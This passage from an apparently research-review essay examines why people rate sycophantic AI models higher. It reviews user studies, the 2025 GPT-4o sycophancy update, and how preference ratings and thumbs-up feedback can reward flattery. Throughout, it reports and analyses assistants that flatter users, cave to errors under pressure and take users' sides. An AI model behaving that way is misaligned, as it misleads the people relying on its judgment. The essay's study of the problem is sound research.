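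*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is a precedent for changing only the question. Some people in the study answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others answered a question that didn't steer them. The paper reports that steering people towards a particular way of comparing the paths produced more useful training data. However, the steering question directed people's attention to a feature of the paths and had nothing to do with pleasure or belief.

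A study would need fewer people if each rater answered both questions, as the 100 raters did in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026). They said which of two answers looked more like a real user's and which they would "prefer to like or endorse", with both questions on one page and instructions to treat them separately. But a rater who has just called an answer accurate may feel obliged to call it better as well. Asking the second question days later is also a problem, because people's choices can change even when the question doesn't. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days, they chose the same side only 68% of the time. A study that asked about "better" on Monday and "accurate" on Thursday would therefore need a control group that answered the same question both times.

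Two additions would make the results more useful to developers. First, experienced editors could score the essays to identify participants who think too well or too badly of their own writing. If those participants call the answer that agrees with them more accurate even when the editors agree with the other one, they are judging accuracy by their own beliefs. Second, raters who didn't write the essays could judge the same pairs of answers. If the wording affected only the essay writers, it would matter little for training data in which raters judge answers to strangers.

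Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking equivalent questions in different words to test whether raters have stable preferences. "Better" and "accurate" aren't equivalent, so different answers to them wouldn't show that raters lack stable preferences. But a third group could be asked which answer is "more correct". If their choices differed from the "accurate" group's as much as the "better" group's did, the likely explanation would be that raters are sensitive to small changes in wording, whether or not feelings are involved.

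## What do people's ratings of AI answers show so far?

Most recent studies of how people respond to AI flattery vary how flattering the assistant is and ask everyone the same questions. But many ask each person several questions, some closer to feeling (was the chat satisfying?) and some closer to judgment (did you trust its reasoning?). That allows a weaker test of the hypothesis than varying the wording would. If the hypothesis is right, a flattering assistant should have a large lead on questions about feeling and a much smaller one on questions about judgment. Few of the questions mention accuracy, so trust, informativeness and objectivity have to stand in for it.

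### An accurate assistant that people liked less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, two researchers at Duke University made four versions of one AI model by varying its instructions. The objective version had to put accuracy above agreement and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version had to affirm the user first and raise any concern gently. The strongly sycophantic version had to agree even when the user was wrong. The baseline version had no extra instructions.

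All four answered 53% or 54% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test. The first column of figures shows how they differed when a simulated user kept arguing for an incorrect answer. The next two columns come from 200 people who each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated each discussion on five-point scales. The last column comes from 198 other people, who each used one of the versions to improve their own emails.

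| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Lead over objective version in respect | Lead over objective version in satisfaction | Average gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Among the other three, ratings did not differ reliably with the amount of flattery. The ratings may have had little room to rise, since the strongly sycophantic version already averaged 4.47 out of 5 for respect. The baseline was also fairly sycophantic. It matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on tests where a neutral assistant would match it half the time.

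The question closest to accuracy was whether participants "trusted the information and reasoning" they received. The baseline led the objective version by 0.52 points on this question, less than its lead in satisfaction (0.64) or respect (0.78). The hypothesis predicts a smaller lead on the question closest to judgment, but the margins of error overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance.

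The policy discussions were also poorly suited to testing for a conflict between feeling and belief. Someone who favours a four-day week both enjoys agreement and finds it convincing, much as the confident sister enjoys and believes a compliment. And because the proposals had no correct answers, participants had little chance to notice a sycophantic version giving in to an error. The researchers acknowledge that they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they can't say whether people would prefer the less accurate assistant after seeing its mistakes.

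The objective version's manner may also have lowered its ratings, since the researchers had told it to skip unnecessary praise and point out flaws without being asked. Its arguments seem to have unsettled people too. Their confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline, although the evidence for a difference across all four versions is borderline.

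The email task is closer to the 1987 experiment, because the assistant commented on people's own work. Each person wrote two emails alone, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then revised each email after at least two rounds of comments from the assistant, which could advise but not rewrite. An AI grader scored the drafts with no information about which version of the assistant had commented on them.

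The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and the final scores were practically the same for all four versions after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first drafts (*p* = .96). People who worked with the objective version added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but their emails were no better. Flattery did no measurable harm here, but the task was easy, which left little room for harm.

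The researchers asked for ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust only after the policy discussions. The people who received feedback on their own writing did not report whether they liked it or whether they thought it was accurate, and a test of the crossfire would need both.

### When the assistant takes sides in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments about personal conflicts in which approval and trust appear together. In one, 804 people read an online forum post about a dispute and imagined being the poster, whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either agreed with the forum or took the poster's side.

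In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the assistant to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much higher people rated the assistant that took their side.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
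|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% | 9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% | 13% |
| Performance trust | 6% | 8% |
| Moral trust | 6% | 9% |

Performance trust is the average of four ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the AI seemed. Moral trust is the average of six, including how truthful and how considerate it seemed. If a person found the AI considerate but doubted that it was truthful, the moral trust score would hide the difference.

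Existing ratings give little sign that people enjoy an assistant's support while doubting its judgment. When people discussed their own disputes, the supportive assistant led by 0.61 points for intended reuse, 0.46 for quality, 0.43 for performance trust and 0.45 for moral trust, all on scales that run to 7. If people had doubted its judgment, trust should have lagged well behind quality, but the two rose by almost the same amount.

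Participants also wrote down their impressions. Some who had talked to the sycophantic assistant described it as "objective" or "fair", and such remarks were about as common among those who had talked to the critical one. Counting remarks is a crude way to measure perceived objectivity, though, since someone can think an assistant is biased and not mention it.

The imagined disputes are relevant to preference raters because many of them judge answers to strangers. The preference for the flattering reply was 9% both when people imagined being someone else and when the quarrel was their own. Imagined approval may therefore be pleasant enough to affect a rater's choice. But the two experiments also differ in other ways, including how much of the AI's writing people read.

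Both experiments compared support with condemnation, not with neutrality, so the results may reflect people's dislike of an AI that calls them unreasonable more than a taste for one that flatters them. The condemning replies may also have been bad advice. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous situations for people to recall, so an assistant that insisted the person was in the wrong was probably mistaken in many cases and deserved a lower quality rating. This explanation fits the imagined disputes less well, because there the critical reply agreed with the forum.

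### Four questions about the same conversation

The clearest sign of a split comes from research that compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it with one of the two assistants. The neutral one presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. Afterwards, everyone rated the support they had received.

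The researchers had separately asked 228 people how important each kind of support would be to them, either from someone close or from an AI. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from someone close than from an AI | Lead of the sycophantic AI over the neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
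| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Certainty (confidence, clarity on next steps) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

People rated the sycophantic assistant much higher on esteem and emotional support, but almost no higher on information. The same people rated the same conversation, so the difference must come from what they were asked about. With 391 participants, the study could have missed a lead in information of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, but that is still far below the 0.73 lead in esteem and emotional support.

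This is what the hypothesis predicts, except that informational support isn't the same as accuracy. An assistant that mostly agrees offers fewer new perspectives, and people can notice that without asking whether anything it said was true. The lead in certainty also fits the hypothesis less well, because being confident about what to do next is closer to a judgment than to a mood.

In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also linked the effect of a sycophantic assistant to how people felt. Compared with people who talked to a neutral assistant, those who talked to the sycophantic one became more inclined to take personal problems to it, relative to friends and family. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of that difference, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and good mood for 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Greater certainty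 did not account for the difference.

### Choosing whom to keep talking to

The researchers then asked 500 participants to each have a three-turn conversation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, labelled only as models A, B and C. The challenging one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. Afterwards, participants picked the model they would most want to continue talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. The published test statistic implies that 125 people chose one of the other two models and 102 chose the other, but it doesn't show which was more popular.

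People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say their choice was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. The two groups gave "most useful advice" as a reason about equally often.

The question may have encouraged participants to answer from feeling. People asked whom they want to keep talking to will naturally think about how the conversation felt, which they might not do if asked which model gave the soundest advice. Still, nearly half of the participants did not choose the sycophantic assistant, so the question did not determine the answer.

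The objectivity result shows only that people who chose the challenging assistant cared about objectivity, or at least gave it as their reason. People who chose the sycophantic one may have considered it objective too, and liked it for another reason. Cheng and colleagues found people who described a sycophantic assistant as objective. To learn whether people who chose the sycophantic assistant doubted it, researchers would have to ask every participant to rate the objectivity of all three assistants.

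Feeling understood is also hard to classify as a feeling or a belief. Ibrahim and colleagues contrast it with the quality of the advice, but Seih and colleagues used almost the same question to measure whether students believed an evaluation. A person who says the sycophantic assistant understood her best may mean that it was kind, that it described her correctly, or both.

The distinction matters for people who doubt themselves. If the awkward woman tells an assistant she is hopeless with strangers and it replies that she is surely charming, self-verification theory predicts she will feel misunderstood.

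### When flattery stops working

Some results go against the idea that people simply enjoy flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people make ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much of a prize to pass to the loser of a contest. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot about some decisions, to one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning" about others, and to no chatbot about the rest.

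The share of considerations that favoured the person's initial leaning was 62% for the ordinary chatbot and 77% for the more sycophantic one. After each conversation, participants rated separately how useful and how enjoyable it had been, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot lower on both and were slightly less inclined to use it again, although the evidence for this last result is weaker (*p* < .10).

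If people rated enjoyment by how good it felt to be agreed with, enjoyment should have risen even if usefulness fell, but enjoyment did not rise. This may be because the decisions rarely touched on what sort of person the participant was, so agreement carried little praise. Several decisions also paid a bonus for the right answer, and a person with money at stake may not enjoy a chatbot that only repeats her own reasons.

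One result from this experiment does look like a conflict within the same person. The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, yet they were less impressed by it. It also seems to have done less to reduce their errors. Ratings of the assistant would not have shown how strongly it had influenced people's judgment of their own answers.

The effect of agreement can also depend on whether it comes with praise. In an experiment reported in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an assistant that either moved towards their opinion or stayed balanced, and that either paid compliments or kept a neutral tone. Agreeing with people made the assistant seem more authentic and raised their trust when its tone was neutral, but had the opposite effect when it paid compliments.

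People's trust didn't depend only on what pleased them. They found agreement convincing when the assistant didn't seem to be trying to please them, but suspicious when it also complimented them. The 1987 students with negative self-views similarly discounted praise by attributing it to the evaluator's way of judging. Still, compliments also raised trust in another way, by making the assistant seem more like a social companion.

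In their study of imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues wrote each AI reply in two styles, one plain and one in the tone of a close friend. By their published coefficients, taking the person's side raised moral trust by about 0.6 points in the plain style but had almost no effect in the friendly style. This difference was only modestly reliable, but it agrees with Sun and Wang's finding that the effects of warmth and agreement don't add together.

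### What a thumbs-up records

Developers have less information than these researchers, because training data often record only which answer a rater chose. As summarised in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. This is evidence of sycophancy in the data, but it doesn't show whether raters liked the agreement or shared the user's mistaken belief.

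When the same raters judge both which answer is best and which is more truthful, as the raters for *PRIMEAPE* did, their data could show how often the two judgments differ. To separate liking from mistaken belief, researchers would also need a record of what each rater believed beforehand.

The best-known failure involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which don't ask users to judge anything specific. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

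The account is OpenAI's early assessment and doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The episode is therefore reasonable evidence that such feedback can reward sycophancy, but weak evidence of how much it did so here.

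A thumbs-up could mean that the user enjoyed the answer, believed it or found that it solved the problem. In the 1987 experiment, praise and criticism affected mood mainly among students who reported their mood immediately, so a rating given right after reading an answer may lean towards enjoyment. No one has shown that waiting a few minutes would change the rating.

OpenAI's testing before the release had a similar weakness. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the company's other evaluations generally looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision. The testers' feeling made them doubt the flattering model, so relying on feeling doesn't always favour flattery. These testers knew the model well and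 were thinking about how it ought to behave, which most users have no reason to do.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that this may not be enough. People who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt more understood from the start than those who talked to the neutral one, and the feeling grew faster. They also continued to find the conversations more helpful. Their satisfaction with their real-world social lives was slightly lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, but a developer who asked users only about the assistant would miss this difference.

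### Liking that spreads, or praise that fits?

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, ratings of quality, trust and intended reuse rose together. This could be a halo effect, in which people who enjoyed the assistant's support rated it highly on everything. Alternatively, the support may have agreed with what most people already thought of their own behaviour, which gave them reason to judge the assistant more competent.

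The published figures make the second explanation plausible. People whose assistant took their side rated their own behaviour 1.04 points more right than people whose assistant condemned them. This was a 25% increase, so the condemned group must have averaged about 4.2 on a 1-to-7 scale, slightly above the midpoint, even after eight rounds of hearing that they were in the wrong. Most participants probably began the conversation thinking they had behaved fairly well. By the earlier calculation, someone fairly sure of herself has reason to think an evaluator more competent if he agrees with her.

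That calculation also accounts for the higher ratings on "capable" and "dependable". A halo effect would more naturally explain why an assistant seems more "meticulous". But the researchers published only the average of the four performance ratings, which doesn't show whether "meticulous" rose as much as the others.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results count against a strong halo. Their participants rated the sycophantic assistant much higher on esteem but hardly higher on information, whereas a general good impression should have raised both ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit a halo better, because their participants' ratings of usefulness and enjoyment moved together. People who used AI at least weekly also found the conversations more useful (by 0.43 standard deviations) and more enjoyable (by 0.49) than people who used it less often, which suggests that a general attitude to AI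 affects both ratings. Frequent users may also be better at getting useful answers.

The two explanations make different predictions for people who think badly of themselves or of what they did. If liking an assistant's answers increases trust in it, these people should trust a supportive assistant more, as everyone else does. If trust depends on whether the answers match what people already think of themselves or their actions, they should trust it less. The table shows how close each study came to identifying these people.

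| Study | Closest measure to a self-view | Why it can't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, policy discussions | Opinion on each proposal and confidence in it | Concerns a policy, not the person |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, emails | Self-rated proficiency in written English | The writers did not rate the assistant |
| Cheng and colleagues | How right the person had been in the dispute | Measured after the AI's verdict |
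| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | How favourably people compared themselves with others | Treated as a result of using the AI |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Which way the person leaned on each decision | Concerns a decision, not the person |
| Sun and Wang | Opinion on self-driving cars | Concerns a technology, not the person |

None of these researchers compared the reactions of people with positive and negative self-views. Cheng and colleagues measured personality with a short questionnaire and found that no trait reliably changed the effect of sycophancy. That is some evidence that the preference for sycophantic answers is widespread, but broad traits such as agreeableness are a poor guide to whether someone thought she had treated her sister badly.

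The email study came closest to providing the needed evidence. Participants rated their own written English, and an assistant then commented on their writing. Asking them whether the comments were accurate would have provided part of that evidence. The sample would still have been a problem, because 127 of the 198 participants called their English advanced and only four chose either of the two lowest levels.

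The most useful unused data come from the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Before the first conversation, participants rated how they compared with others, and after each conversation they rated how well the assistant had understood them. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether people who rated themselves poorly felt less understood by the sycophantic assistant. The comparison is imperfect, since that assistant supported people's opinions and reasoning and may have said little about their traits.

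Researchers would also have to decide what counts as sycophancy towards someone with a negative self-view, because the term covers two opposite kinds of behaviour. Cheng and colleagues give an example of praise that contradicts what the user believes, in which she writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the assistant assures her she didn't.

The Duke researchers found the other kind when they tested the baseline assistant. They asked it for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work, sometimes adding that the user really liked or disliked the piece. Leaving out ties, its feedback was more positive than usual in 94.7% of cases when the user liked the work, and in only 2.2% when the user disliked it. A woman who tells the assistant she dislikes her own essay would probably get harsher comments than if she had said nothing. The comments would match her own view, and if she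 is like the students in 1987, she would find them accurate and feel worse for reading them.
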